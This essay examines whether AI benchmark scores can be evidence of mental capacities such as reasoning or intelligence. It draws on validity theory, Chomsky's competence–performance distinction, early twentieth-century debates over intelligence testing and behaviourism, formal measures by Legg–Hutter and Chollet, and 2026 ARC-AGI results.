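# Whether benchmark performance can be evidence of an underlying mental capacity

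## What does a benchmark score record, and what is a mental capacity?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems, usually to compare them. Many people also treat the scores as evidence that a system has a mental capacity, such as reasoning or intelligence. Psychologists have made similar inferences about people since the early twentieth century, when they began to treat results on puzzles and vocabulary questions as measures of mental ability. By the 1920s, behaviourists and other critics were disputing this interpretation. The dispute has returned with large language models. These models learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and developers then usually train them further to answer questions and follow instructions. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a common pattern in which a model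 does well on a mathematics benchmark and researchers conclude that it has a general ability to reason mathematically. Whether that conclusion is justified depends partly on what the score records and partly on what a mental capacity is.

### The parts of a benchmark

Most benchmarks for language models consist of a list of questions (the items), an answer key, a rule for marking each reply against the key, and an average of the marks. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly typical one, with 1,078 questions at middle-school level and 1,150 at high-school level. A reply to a recall question earns 1 or 0. A reply to a question about a concept or its application can also earn half a mark. Another language model marks the replies, and an empty reply or a refusal earns nothing.

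A single benchmark can yield several scores. Schroeder and colleagues asked each model every question three times, and they report both the result of the first run and the result of a majority vote over all three. They also average the results in two ways, one weighting each question equally and the other weighting each area of science equally.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the general recipe as an average error:

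average error = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of items, f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to item i, yᵢ is the answer in the key, and ℓ is the marking rule, which scores any mismatch between the two answers as a number. If the rule gives 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, a model that gets 90 of 100 items right has an average error of 0.1.

The marking rule can produce odd scores. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was for years the standard test of image recognition. Its contest allowed a model five guesses per photograph and counted the answer as correct if any of them matched the label. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that the guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" therefore earn full marks for a picture of a miniature schnauzer. A list that includes two other kinds of schnauzer and an Irish terrier, but not the correct label, earns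 none.

An intelligence test has the same parts. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) gives the example of a number sequence, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, which the test-taker has to continue. The tester scores 21 as an error of 0 and any other answer as an error of 1, then averages the errors over all the items. The procedure is the same for a schoolchild and a language model. Psychologists, however, have thought much harder than AI researchers about what must be true before the score is evidence about the test-taker, a subject called validity theory.

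### Four claims that a score might support

Somebody who sees a score of 90 out of 100 might go on to assert any of the following.

1. The system got these items right.
2. It would do as well on new items of the same kind.
3. It would succeed across varied conditions.
4. It has an internal capacity that explains the success.

A benchmark score records a system's performance on one fixed set of items, meaning what it did on particular occasions under particular conditions. There is little room for error in this record apart from mistakes in the answer key or the marking.

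The claim that the system would do as well on new items of the same kind is a prediction. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify it: the model is independent of the test items (its developers did not train it on them, for example), the items are independent draws from a single population, and there are enough of them. The standard error measures the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of items. With 100 such items and 90 right answers, it is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or three percentage points, so the long-run success rate probably lies between 84 and 96 per cent.

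The other two conditions are harder to check. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, following the original method for collecting photographs. Existing models did about 11 to 14 per cent worse on the new pictures, though their ranking stayed the same. Recht's group attributed the drop to subtle differences in the photographs rather than to years of tuning models against the old test. If they were right, "items of the same kind" covers fewer items than it seems to, because even subtle differences between photographs can lower scores.

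A prediction of success across varied conditions is broader, and it must state which conditions it covers. A behavioural disposition is what a system would do, and how reliably, across a stated range of conditions. For example, a disposition to multiply correctly is broader if it covers problems written in words as well as digits, and broader still if it covers multiplication within a question about prices. The evidence that ImageNet scores support such broader predictions is mixed. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that models that do better on ImageNet also tend to do better on other collections of photographs, but their absolute scores often fall a long way, and small corruptions of an image can cause sharp failures. An ImageNet score therefore supports comparisons between models over a much wider range of conditions than it supports any particular success rate.

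A claim about an internal capacity differs from the other claims because it offers an explanation. A capacity is whatever property of a system would explain its successes across varied tasks, and philosophers disagree about whether such a property is more than a disposition to behave. AI evaluators mostly write "capability", sometimes meaning a disposition and sometimes a capacity, which can make it hard to tell how much they are asserting. Freiesleben and Zezulka ask for more evidence at this step than at the others. Anyone who infers a capacity needs a theory of what it is and how it relates to other capacities, as well as test items that the theory connects with it.

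### Two systems with the same score

Suppose a publisher has printed 100 multiplication problems with their answers. Ninety ask for the product of two three-digit numbers, such as 347 × 286, and ten ask for the product of two six-digit numbers. Two systems take the test and each gets 90 right.

The calculating system does long multiplication, but it has too little working space for six-digit numbers and gets those ten problems wrong. The recalling system has stored only the ninety shorter problems with their answers, and it looks up each question. The two records agree on every item, so studying the answer sheets could not tell the systems apart, though other tests could.

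| Test | Calculating system | Recalling system |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 published problems | 90 right | 90 right |
| 100 new problems of the same make-up | 90 right | almost certainly 0 right |
| The published problems, with extra working space | 100 right | 90 right |

The recalling system scores zero because it has stored so few of the possible problems. The 900 three-digit numbers form 810,000 ordered pairs, and the system has stored 90 of them. A random new pair has a one in 9,000 chance of being in the store, so the expected number of right answers on ninety new three-digit problems is 0.01.

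The bottom row of the table adapts a comparison between two devices from *Finitary Models of Language Users* (1963), by the psychologist George Miller and the linguist Noam Chomsky. One device stores the rules of arithmetic but has only enough memory to carry out some computations. Its designers built the other to do only those computations. The two behave identically until somebody supplies extra memory. Then the device with the rules improves without further instruction, while an engineer would have to redesign the other. Miller and Chomsky thought only the device with the rules had any psychological relevance, because people improve when they get memory aids.

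Their restricted device could calculate any three-digit product rather than look it up in a table. It could then solve every new three-digit problem and still fail at six digits, even with unlimited paper. Success on new items of the same kind therefore doesn't show how far that success extends.

The calculating and recalling systems also differ in their causal basis, the internal features that, together with the situation, produce the answers. The philosopher Nicholas Shea distinguishes computations that depend on the particular contents they handle from those that run the same way whatever the contents. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) applies this distinction to language models. Completing "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" depends on the particular contents, as does looking up the answer to 347 × 286. Long multiplication is the second kind of computation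 because it follows the same procedure for any digits.

But the stored answers inside the recalling system explain its success too. Anyone who credits only the calculating system with a capacity to multiply needs a reason for preferring one kind of inner explanation to the other. The reason might be the wider disposition that comes with the calculating procedure, or it might be something about the procedure itself.

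Actual language models are not look-up tables. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by searching a giant database of all possible exchanges, and sceptics sometimes liken language models to it. Millière and Buckner reject the literal comparison. They acknowledge that the models memorise some passages word for word, but point out that they can memorise only a limited amount and that they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. The recalling system is therefore a simplification. A real model could recall some answers and work out others, and evidence that it worked out one answer would not show that it worked out the rest.

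### Competence and performance

The usual terms for the gap between what people know and what they do come from Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). Competence is a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance is the actual use of the language in concrete situations. Limited memory, distraction and error all affect performance, so it would directly reflect competence only in an ideal speaker. For example, Chomsky held that the phrase "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out" is grammatical, although it is clumsy and hard to follow. He attributed such difficulties to things like the limits of memory rather than to gaps in anyone's grammar. He accepted that habits and dispositions to respond may be evidence of the underlying knowledge, but denied that they could be what a serious linguistics studies. In these terms, the calculating system's ten wrong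 answers are failures of performance, like the slips of a person who knows the rules of arithmetic but is working in their head.

Researchers now apply the distinction to machines. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, warn that passing or failing a single test does not settle whether a capacity is present. A child can fail a test about another person's false belief because the wording of the question confuses her. A language model that has not been trained to answer questions can fail the same test because it does not reply in the required format, even though it gives the correct completion a higher probability than the alternatives. Millière and Buckner treat performance as evidence of competence, but evidence that further findings may overturn. Schroeder and colleagues are more cautious and present their science scores only as measures of performance,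 although their title refers to the models' "understanding".

The distinction can protect any claim if it is used carelessly, because a defender can dismiss every failure as a slip of performance. The multiplication example shows how to test such a defence. If lack of memory caused the ten errors, they should disappear when extra working space is provided. If they do not, the defender has to find another explanation or give up the claim.

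### What people expect when they hear "reasoning"

The choice between these claims matters more because words like "reasoning" have no narrow technical meaning. Freiesleben notes that we expect a person with strong reasoning skills to be good at mathematical problems or complicated legal cases, and that we tend to assume they have broad knowledge and a good memory as well. People bring the same expectations to a language model when they read that it can reason.

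Philosophers also disagree about what "reasoning" means. Millière and Buckner describe a range of accounts, including a demanding one from Paul Boghossian, which requires a reasoner to take the premises to justify the conclusion. The most permissive account requires only that general procedures, sensitive to structure, guide the steps. There is a fair case that the calculating system reasons in the permissive sense, but hardly any that it does in Boghossian's. Two people could therefore agree about everything the system does and still disagree about whether it reasons.

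Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people generalise from one of a language model's answers to another. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The study collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks. For most random pairs of questions, participants did not revise their estimate, so people do not simply assume that a machine that is good at one thing is good at everything. But where mistakes had serious consequences, short interactions left people overconfident about the largest models. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the result does not show how current ones would fare, though people's habits of generalising have probably changed less.

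People have this habit with other people as well as with machines. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which people projected their own preferences onto an AI system about as strongly as onto other people. The experiment studied choices rather than abilities.

Vafa and colleagues use two imaginary models to show how misjudging what a model can do leads to errors. Both models answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which would be surprising in a student. A user who recognises the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic and gets no errors. The same user is impressed by the second model's calculus and gives it questions in all three subjects. The second model can do everything the first can and more, but if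 the questions are divided equally among the subjects, it gets a third of them wrong.

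## Is it circular to define intelligence as adaptive behaviour?

Many early twentieth-century psychologists defined intelligence as the ability to adapt to new circumstances. The idea goes back to the philosopher Herbert Spencer, who defined life as "the continuous adjustment of internal relations to external relations". The psychologist Charles Spearman wrote in *The Abilities of Man* (1927) that Spencer attributed the mental part of this adjustment to intelligence.

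The German psychologist William Stern narrowed the idea to "general adaptability to the new problems and conditions of life", and he required the adjustment to be conscious. This excludes reflexes and habits. A driver who brakes at a red light out of habit doesn't meet Stern's definition, but one who works out a route round a flooded road does. The Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède held much the same view, and Spearman uses one formula for both men, "conscious adaptation to new situations". According to the encyclopedia entry *Claparède, Édouard*, his "law of awareness" holds that people become aware of their mental mechanisms only when they meet a conflict or a problem. That may be why the formula combines consciousness with novelty.

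Defining intelligence as adaptive behaviour could be circular in three ways. "Adaptive" might just mean "intelligent" (the definitional charge). People might infer intelligence from adaptive behaviour and then cite intelligence as the cause of that same behaviour (the explanatory charge). Or testers might choose their tests because the results match their existing beliefs about who is intelligent (the evidential charge).

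### What "adaptive" means

The charge of circularity arises from cases of adaptation that nobody would call intelligent. Stockton (1921), in *The Definition of Intelligence in Relation to Modern Methods of Mental Measurement*, points out that a cliff adapts to its environment when it yields to wind and water, as does an iron rail when it expands in the heat. Excluding the rail by saying that only intelligent adaptation counts would make the definition circular. Stockton instead argues that outside forces adapt the rail, whereas an intelligent creature adapts itself, through some inner selection that makes its behaviour harder to predict. This criterion is not circular, but unpredictability is a doubtful mark of intelligence, because in a chess position with one good move, the strong player is easier to predict than the beginner.

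In *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, a 1921 symposium of leading American psychologists, Colvin worried that defining intelligence as "adaptability to environment" would include ants, bees and wasps, which adapt almost entirely by instinct. But he thought Stern's definition, which referred to new problems, was too narrow because it excluded animals that can learn only by trial and error. He preferred to equate intelligence with the capacity to learn.

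To escape the definitional charge, one needs a way of telling whether behaviour succeeded without first deciding whether it was intelligent. Witmer (1922), in *Intelligence?*, defined intelligence as the ability to solve a new problem and saw how few such criteria there are. Good judgment, he wrote, is in the last analysis "my judgment" or that of some group, and the only other criterion is a successful outcome. His clinic used a board with eleven blocks that a child had to fit into place. About a quarter of three-year-olds managed it, no more than half of four-year-olds, and nearly all six-year-olds. Nobody needs an opinion about a child's intelligence to see whether the blocks are in their holes. (Witmer also measured how new a problem is by how many people fail it, which risks a small circle of its own.)

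Spencer and Stern also had independent criteria, but different ones. For Spencer, as Spearman reads him, adaptation meant the furtherance of racial life, and for Stern it meant the fulfilment of a purpose. A couple who remain childless by choice fulfil a purpose without furthering racial life. The word "situation" was also unclear. Stern seemed to count any task that confronts a person, which makes every test item a new situation. The psychologist Stanley Porteus understood the word differently and argued that the tests of the time did not require people to deal with new situations. Spearman called the word "adaptation" equivocal and thought the wide agreement on the definition was mostly verbal. He was probably right, but ambiguity is a different fault from circularity. Once a writer chooses survival or the achievement of a purpose as the criterion, the definition no longer depends on the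 word "intelligent".

Ernst Meumann, another German psychologist, objected that Stern's definition provides no way to judge the value of different kinds of adaptation (reported in Terman, 1921). Choosing a sense does not answer this objection. A clerk who masters a new filing system and a pickpocket who masters a new railway station have both adapted, but we cannot tell from the definition whose achievement is greater. Meumann would first find out what is demanded of intelligence, then analyse the mental functions that meet the demand. Terman thought only this approach was likely to bring psychologists closer to a solution.

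Meumann (1913) accepted that a definition of intelligence could mention purposes. In *Intelligenz und Wille*, he called intelligence the capacity for thinking and judging, but added that this description was incomplete without the achievements people expect of an intelligent person. He objected that "adaptation" leaves those achievements unspecified.

### May a definition state only a function?

Spearman also complained that the definition, even if made unambiguous, would give only the purpose that intelligence serves and not what intelligence is. Neurons serve to integrate bodily reactions, he noted, but a proper definition of "neuron" has to pick out the nerve cell with all its branches. Psychologists also disagreed about which mental operation produces adaptation. Spencer had settled on association, while Stern and Claparède seemed to have almost anything else in mind. Spearman suspected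 that operations of every kind might contribute.

The natural reply is that many sound definitions identify a class of things by their function, without explaining how those things work. A corkscrew, for example, is a tool for removing corks, whether it uses a screw, two prongs or compressed air. If "intelligence" is this kind of word, it does not matter that several operations produce adaptation, or that different creatures use different ones.

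This seems right, but a definition by function still has to settle which performances belong to the function. Terman had argued in 1916 that psychologists could measure intelligence before they knew its nature, as physicists had done with electricity. Spearman answered that a physicist need not know the inner nature of electricity but must know which galvanometer is in the circuit. Testers did not even agree on which performances to test. The American Army's tests, for example, left out memorising, while those of the French psychologist Alfred Binet included it.

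The reply also limits how intelligence can be used in explanations. "It drew the cork because it is a corkscrew" is a poor explanation, and anyone who defines intelligence purely by what it achieves has to be just as careful about citing it as a cause.

### The sleep-inducing power of opium

In Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), a candidate for a medical degree explains that opium puts people to sleep because it contains a sleep-inducing power, and the examiners applaud. The circularity objection is that "she solved the problem because she is intelligent" explains just as little. Critics have made a similar objection to explaining behaviour by instinct.

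Some psychologists did reason this way. *On the Relation of Intelligence to Efficiency* (1915) explains that when we call a person competent after watching him do something efficiently, we credit him with some intelligence and treat that intelligence as "an active agent" behind the efficiency. The efficient performance is therefore evidence for the same agent that is used to explain it.

Inferring a cause from its effects is common, including in medicine, and the candidate's answer isn't completely empty. It implies that something in the opium, not the warmth of the room, made the patient sleep. But it describes that something only by its effect. Chemists later isolated morphine from opium, and pharmacologists found the brain receptors it acts on. They could then identify the cause without watching anyone fall asleep, and could ask what opium would do without its morphine.

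Even without finding such a cause, a psychologist can make the claim about intelligence informative by using it to predict new behaviour. Thorndike argued in the symposium that the value of a test score depends on how well it predicts someone's success at other intellectual work. For a twelve-year-old boy with ordinary American opportunities, he thought the combined score from several standard tests would predict fairly accurately how the boy would cope with book-learning for some years. It would predict less accurately how he would think about machines, crops or merchandise, and perhaps less accurately still how he would think about other people. Witmer similarly treated a diagnosis of intelligence as an expectation that someone will succeed in many tasks where failure is more likely than success.

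These predictions can turn out false, so the claim no longer just redescribes the original test. But a correct prediction does not establish what caused the success. The system in the multiplication example that recalls its answers would repeat its 90 right answers every day, and an observer could predict this perfectly without supposing that it can multiply. Thorndike thought that assuming a general power that determines a boy's ability in every intellectual task would contradict everything known about how intellect is organised.

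Another contributor to the symposium, Rudolf Pintner, did propose a cause. Following Colvin, he defined intelligence as the ability to adapt adequately to relatively new situations, and he attributed this ability to the general modifiability of the nervous system. This explanation could avoid circularity if researchers can measure modifiability in the nerves themselves. If the only evidence of modifiability is that a person learns quickly, it explains quick learning no better than a "sleep-inducing power" explains why opium causes sleep.

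### Tests chosen to agree with teachers

The evidential charge has the most direct support in the testers' own writings. Stern doubted that comparing tests with one another could reveal their worth, and he wanted a criterion from outside the experiment. A review of his *The Psychological Methods of Testing Intelligence* (1914) quotes him as choosing the teacher's estimate of the pupils. Colvin suggested checking tests on groups "of known intelligence and ability", but did not say how to establish either. By 1927 Spearman considered the agreement between tests and teachers unsurprising, because testers had selected the tests to produce it. He added that, for all anyone knew, both the tests and the teachers' estimates reflected a keenness to show off.

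Terman's use of Meumann's method has the same weakness. He concluded that the important differences between people are not in seeing, hearing or steering a car, because a "moron" (the period's term for someone with a mild intellectual disability) does these about as well as a genius. He therefore decided which tasks demand intelligence by comparing people whom others had already classified as more or less intelligent.

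Selecting items can by itself make a test agree closely with a teacher's ranking. Suppose thirty children answer 100 items that have nothing to do with ability, each getting every item right or wrong by the toss of a coin. A tester keeps the twenty items whose results best match the teacher's ranking of the class. Correlation measures the match, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. Chance scatters the items' correlations around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.19, so the best twenty average about 0.26. Their combined score typically correlates with the teacher's ranking at about 0.77, which looks like an excellent test, but the expected correlation in the next class is zero.

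Trying the test on a new class can therefore show whether its agreement with the teacher's ratings was due to luck, but not whether it was due to a prejudice, since the next teacher may share it. Stern had three teachers rate one class and was encouraged by how well they agreed, but three teachers who all overrate talkative children would also agree.

Outcomes that do not depend on anyone's opinion of the child are better evidence. Spearman describes a woman who did very badly on the tests but ran the housekeeping of a Fifth Avenue hotel, directing about fifty maids, three carpenters, two decorators and a plumber. The psychologist Marion Trabue, who had himself built mental tests, insisted that she was intelligent regardless of her scores. This was still his judgement, but her success in the job supported it.

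Using prior judgements to build a test does not by itself invalidate it. People first checked thermometers against their own sense of hot and cold. They later trusted the thermometer when the two disagreed, because thermometers agreed with one another and their readings fitted laws about boiling, freezing and the expansion of gases. A mental test needs comparable support before we can trust it over a teacher's judgement. Terman warned against the shortcut of defining intelligence solely as the ability to pass a given scale, which is close to the definition the psychologist Edwin Boring proposed in 1923.

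### Legg and Hutter's formula

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter turned the old idea into mathematics. Informally, they define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Formally:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, which means any rule that chooses the next action from everything observed so far.
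- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a numerical reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment on some chosen reference computer.
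- Υ(π), the result, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) makes simple environments count for more. An environment that needs ten more bits counts about a thousandth as much.

Suppose there are only three environments, whose shortest programs are one, two and three bits long. A specialist performs perfectly in the simplest environment and badly in the other two, while a generalist performs moderately well in all three.

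| Environment | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (1 bit) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| B (2 bits) | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| C (3 bits) | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Weighted total | | 0.55 | 0.525 |

The specialist wins narrowly. On another reference computer, C might take one bit to describe and A three. The specialist's score would then drop to 0.175 while the generalist's stayed at 0.525, although neither had changed its behaviour. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that a suitable choice of reference computer can push any computable agent's score as close as one likes to the top or bottom of the scale. Researchers can also only approximate the measure, because no general procedure exists for calculating K.

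The formula is not circular by definition, because reward is a number that the environment supplies, and its definition doesn't mention intelligence. The weights also meet Meumann's objection, because they fix the value of each kind of adaptation. But simplicity may not be the right basis for the weights. Legg and Hutter appeal to Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, but an employer or a teacher might care far more about a complicated environment full of people than about one that a short program can describe.

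Legg and Hutter's measure, Υ, fares worse on the explanatory charge if anyone uses it to explain success. Υ summarises how well an agent would do across environments, so it describes a very broad behavioural disposition. Anyone who cites a high Υ as the cause of success in environment A is citing a total that already includes that success. An enormous table of stored responses would also get the same Υ as an agent that reasons, if the two would always act alike. But Legg and Hutter offered Υ as a definition and a measure, so they can give the corkscrew reply.

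The charge of evidential circularity partly applies to Legg and Hutter's definition. Their formula doesn't use teachers' rankings, but they drew on psychologists' informal definitions and defended the formula partly by showing that it puts a random agent, a chess computer and some more flexible agents in a sensible order. This relies to a small extent on prior judgement. The problem would become serious if somebody chose the reference computer because it gave the ranking they expected.

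### Why Chollet measures efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. He argues against measuring skill itself, because developers can make a system reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited practice. The resulting score may be due more to the developers than to the system.

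His measure depends on what the system started with (its priors), how much practice it had (its experience), and how far the test departs from that practice (the generalisation difficulty). Very roughly, each task contributes its generalisation difficulty divided by the sum of priors and experience. If two learners start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard in long multiplication, one after 20 worked examples and the other after 20,000, the first is more intelligent by this measure. The recalling system earns nothing for its 90 right answers, because it already had them all and the test required no generalisation.

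Chollet's definition keeps success separate from intelligence, since one can count right answers and practice examples without using the word "intelligence". It doesn't specify what makes a learner efficient, so Spearman's complaint applies to it as much as to Stern's definition. Someone also has to choose the range of tasks. Chollet chose tasks that rely on knowledge nearly all people share, such as the idea of an object or of small numbers, which makes comparisons with people fairer but also makes the measure human-centred.

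### The ARC-AGI tests in late 2026

Chollet's paper came with a test, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each item shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, and the test-taker has to apply the rule to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles of the same type. ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal.

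AI systems have now largely solved all three ARC-AGI tests. The *Results* page of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November 2026 at 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. In the spring, the leading models scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. In the foundation's yearly contest, which limits computing power, the best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24 per cent (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026) to 91.25 per cent a year later (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

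ARC-AGI-3 also measures efficiency by counting a player's actions. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra beat this baseline on 96 per cent of levels and needed 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level on average. By the test's own standard, it learned the games more efficiently than people do. But the test counts only actions within a game, whereas Chollet's definition would also take into account everything the model learned in training and whatever people brought from years of ordinary life.

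The evidential charge applies to these tests in an unusual form. ARC Prize says it aims to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and a system that can learn any skill as efficiently as a person. It checks that people can solve the games, and it replaces its tests as AI improves. Selecting tasks this way partly explains the low scores of machines available at the time, as selection partly explained the coin-toss items' agreement with the teacher, but it does not explain high scores by later machines. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI, and Astra's result went against that expectation. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not call the model a general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and closed goals. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will target the invention of new ideas.

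The scores alone don't show what caused the success, but changing the testing conditions reveals part of the cause. At one setting of reasoning effort, Astra scored 54.8 per cent when it could carry forward only its own visible notes, and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for an earlier model. Like the extra working space in the multiplication example, these changes identify something that contributes to success, but they do not single out one power that underlies the rest. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a contest system that scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on the one for ARC-AGI-3, and credits the result to many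 complementary choices of design and training.

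## What did the behaviourists of the 1920s object to in mental tests?

During the First World War the US Army gave mental tests to about 1.7 million men. Recruits who could read English took Alpha, which had questions on arithmetic, vocabulary and general information, and most of the others took Beta, which used pictures and diagrams. The psychologist Robert Yerkes, who directed the programme, wrote with Clarence Yoakum in *Army Mental Tests* (1920) that a soldier's grade depended mainly on his inborn intelligence and only to some extent on his education. Schools and employers took up similar tests after the war, and the public learned with some alarm that the average American had a "mental age" of about fourteen, meaning the score of a typical fourteen-year-old.

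Behaviourists who criticised mental tests objected to inferring a capacity, especially an inherited one, from the behaviour the tests recorded. John B. Watson, who launched the movement in 1913, wanted psychologists to study what people and animals do, including what they say, and to give up describing consciousness. Mental tests suited this aim, since an examiner sets a problem and writes down what somebody does, and Watson approved of them. His manifesto, *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views It*, lists the psychology of tests among the branches that were thriving because they relied so little on introspection.

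Other people's objections are easily mistaken for the behaviourists' own. Jacob Robert Kantor and Zing-Yang Kuo shared Watson's aim of describing behaviour as responses to stimuli. The sociologist Luther Lee Bernard agreed with Watson about the importance of upbringing, but in *Instinct* (1924) he treats "the behaviorists" as a separate group and calls them near-biologists. Edwin Boring and Edward Thorndike were not behaviourists in Watson's sense, and both defended the tests, though more cautiously than Yerkes. Walter Lippmann, who attacked the tests in a series of magazine articles in 1922, was a journalist.

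### Tests of acquired skill

Bernard wrote in *An Introduction to Social Psychology* (1926) that nobody can observe a capacity directly. We see only the skills a person has acquired, and a test samples those skills, so native capacity is "an abstraction". He thought a score shows only what a child has learned in the conditions she grew up in, not how much she is able to learn. He added that the testers admitted this themselves. Robert Woodworth, whose textbook account of the tests Bernard largely followed, had written that a person's intelligence at any age depends on what he has learned before.

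Bernard's best example was the Army's Alpha test. Critics had complained that it discriminated against manual workers by asking for the exact meaning of words such as "lugubrious", "encomium" and "recondite", and against women because parts of it required training in arithmetic. Bernard suspected that it was also unfair to people in remote rural areas. Testers had tried to avoid such problems by asking about everyday matters instead of schoolwork, or by setting manual tasks that needed no language. Bernard replied that experience and training also affect how people perform on those tests.

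Suppose a test asks for the meanings of 50 unusual words. Ann grew up among books, has met all 50 and knows 40. Ben has met only 25 and knows 20. Carl has met all 50 and also knows 20. Ben and Carl get the same score, but Ben has learned four-fifths of the words he met, as Ann has, while Carl has learned two-fifths. To work this out, you would need to know which words each of them had met as well as their scores.

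So Bernard was right that we cannot infer an inborn capacity from a score alone. But the example does not support the idea that there are no capacities. Calling the test unfair to Ben assumes that he learns words as readily as Ann does, and readiness to learn is itself a capacity. Thorndike thought testers could deal with the problem by comparing people with similar opportunities and making an allowance where opportunities differed, but he did not explain how to calculate the allowance.

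Bernard believed in capacities more than the word "abstraction" suggests. He pictured a person's acquired skills as a small circle inside a larger one, which represented everything the person was organically capable of. The tests measured the acquired skills, and he thought it obvious that they could never reveal more intelligence than a person had the inherited capacity for. He also warned against treating an organic limit as an inherited one, since infections, poisons or hormonal disturbances before birth might damage a child whose inheritance was normal.

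The testers' main argument for heredity was that a child's intelligence quotient, or IQ (mental age divided by actual age, times 100), changes little over the years. Bernard answered that children acquire most of their basic habits and attitudes before the age of six, and that these also tend to last. Boring, in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), accepted that intelligence was largely settled by the age of five, but pointed out that this could have happened in infancy, in the womb or at conception. Family histories did not decide the matter, because the generations of "feeble-minded" people described in the best-known ones had passed on a bad environment as well as any hereditary traits.

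Bernard went too far when he concluded that statistics could prove nothing about heredity because they only count cases. Adoption separates the parents who supply a child's genes from those who supply the home. In 1928 the psychologist Barbara Burks published a study comparing foster children with children living with their own parents. The design has its own difficulties, but it addresses the confusion Bernard complained of.

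### Watson and the swordsman's son

Watson went further than Bernard in his book *Behaviorism* (1925), concluding that nobody inherits capacity, talent or temperament. He thought people inherit their bodies and acquire the rest through training. He imagined a fine swordsman whose son also becomes one. Most people would say the son had inherited his father's talent, but Watson would say he had inherited his father's slender build and been trained by a father who gave him a tiny sword when he was a year old and talked of fencing on all their walks.

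Bernard made much the same argument about musicians. Long fingers and flexible wrists help a pianist, and these may well run in families, but many people with long fingers cannot play. Both men objected to inferring from a skill that someone had inherited a power for exactly that skill. Neither example is evidence against a capacity that the boy or the pianist has acquired.

Watson explained why he thought so little needed to be inherited in his side of a 1924 debate with the psychologist William McDougall, printed as *Behaviorism* (Watson, 1929). He described how an infant who at first fears only loud noises and loss of support will come to fear any object that the experimenter shows while striking a steel bar. The old response has become attached to a new stimulus. Watson argued that even a hundred inborn responses could be combined in this way into many millions of patterns, far more than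 anybody's life requires. The arithmetic is right, since there are about 75 million ways to choose just five things out of a hundred. But it shows only that training could produce a huge variety of behaviour, not that every child would learn a given pattern equally easily.

H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells made this objection in *The Science of Life*, a popular survey of biology. They agreed that the human mind is mostly acquired, but called it absurd to assume that every infant begins as a blank sheet of the same texture, with the same capacity for taking impressions. This seems to me the decisive point against Watson's conclusion, if not against his experiments, because infants could all begin equally blank and still respond differently to the same experience.

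B. F. Skinner, the best-known behaviourist of the next generation, found it hard to understand why people said behaviourists neglected innate endowment. In *About Behaviorism* (1974) he noted that Watson had repeatedly referred to people's "hereditary and habit equipment". Watson did, but he meant bodily structure and simple responses, and he denied that the equipment included capacities.

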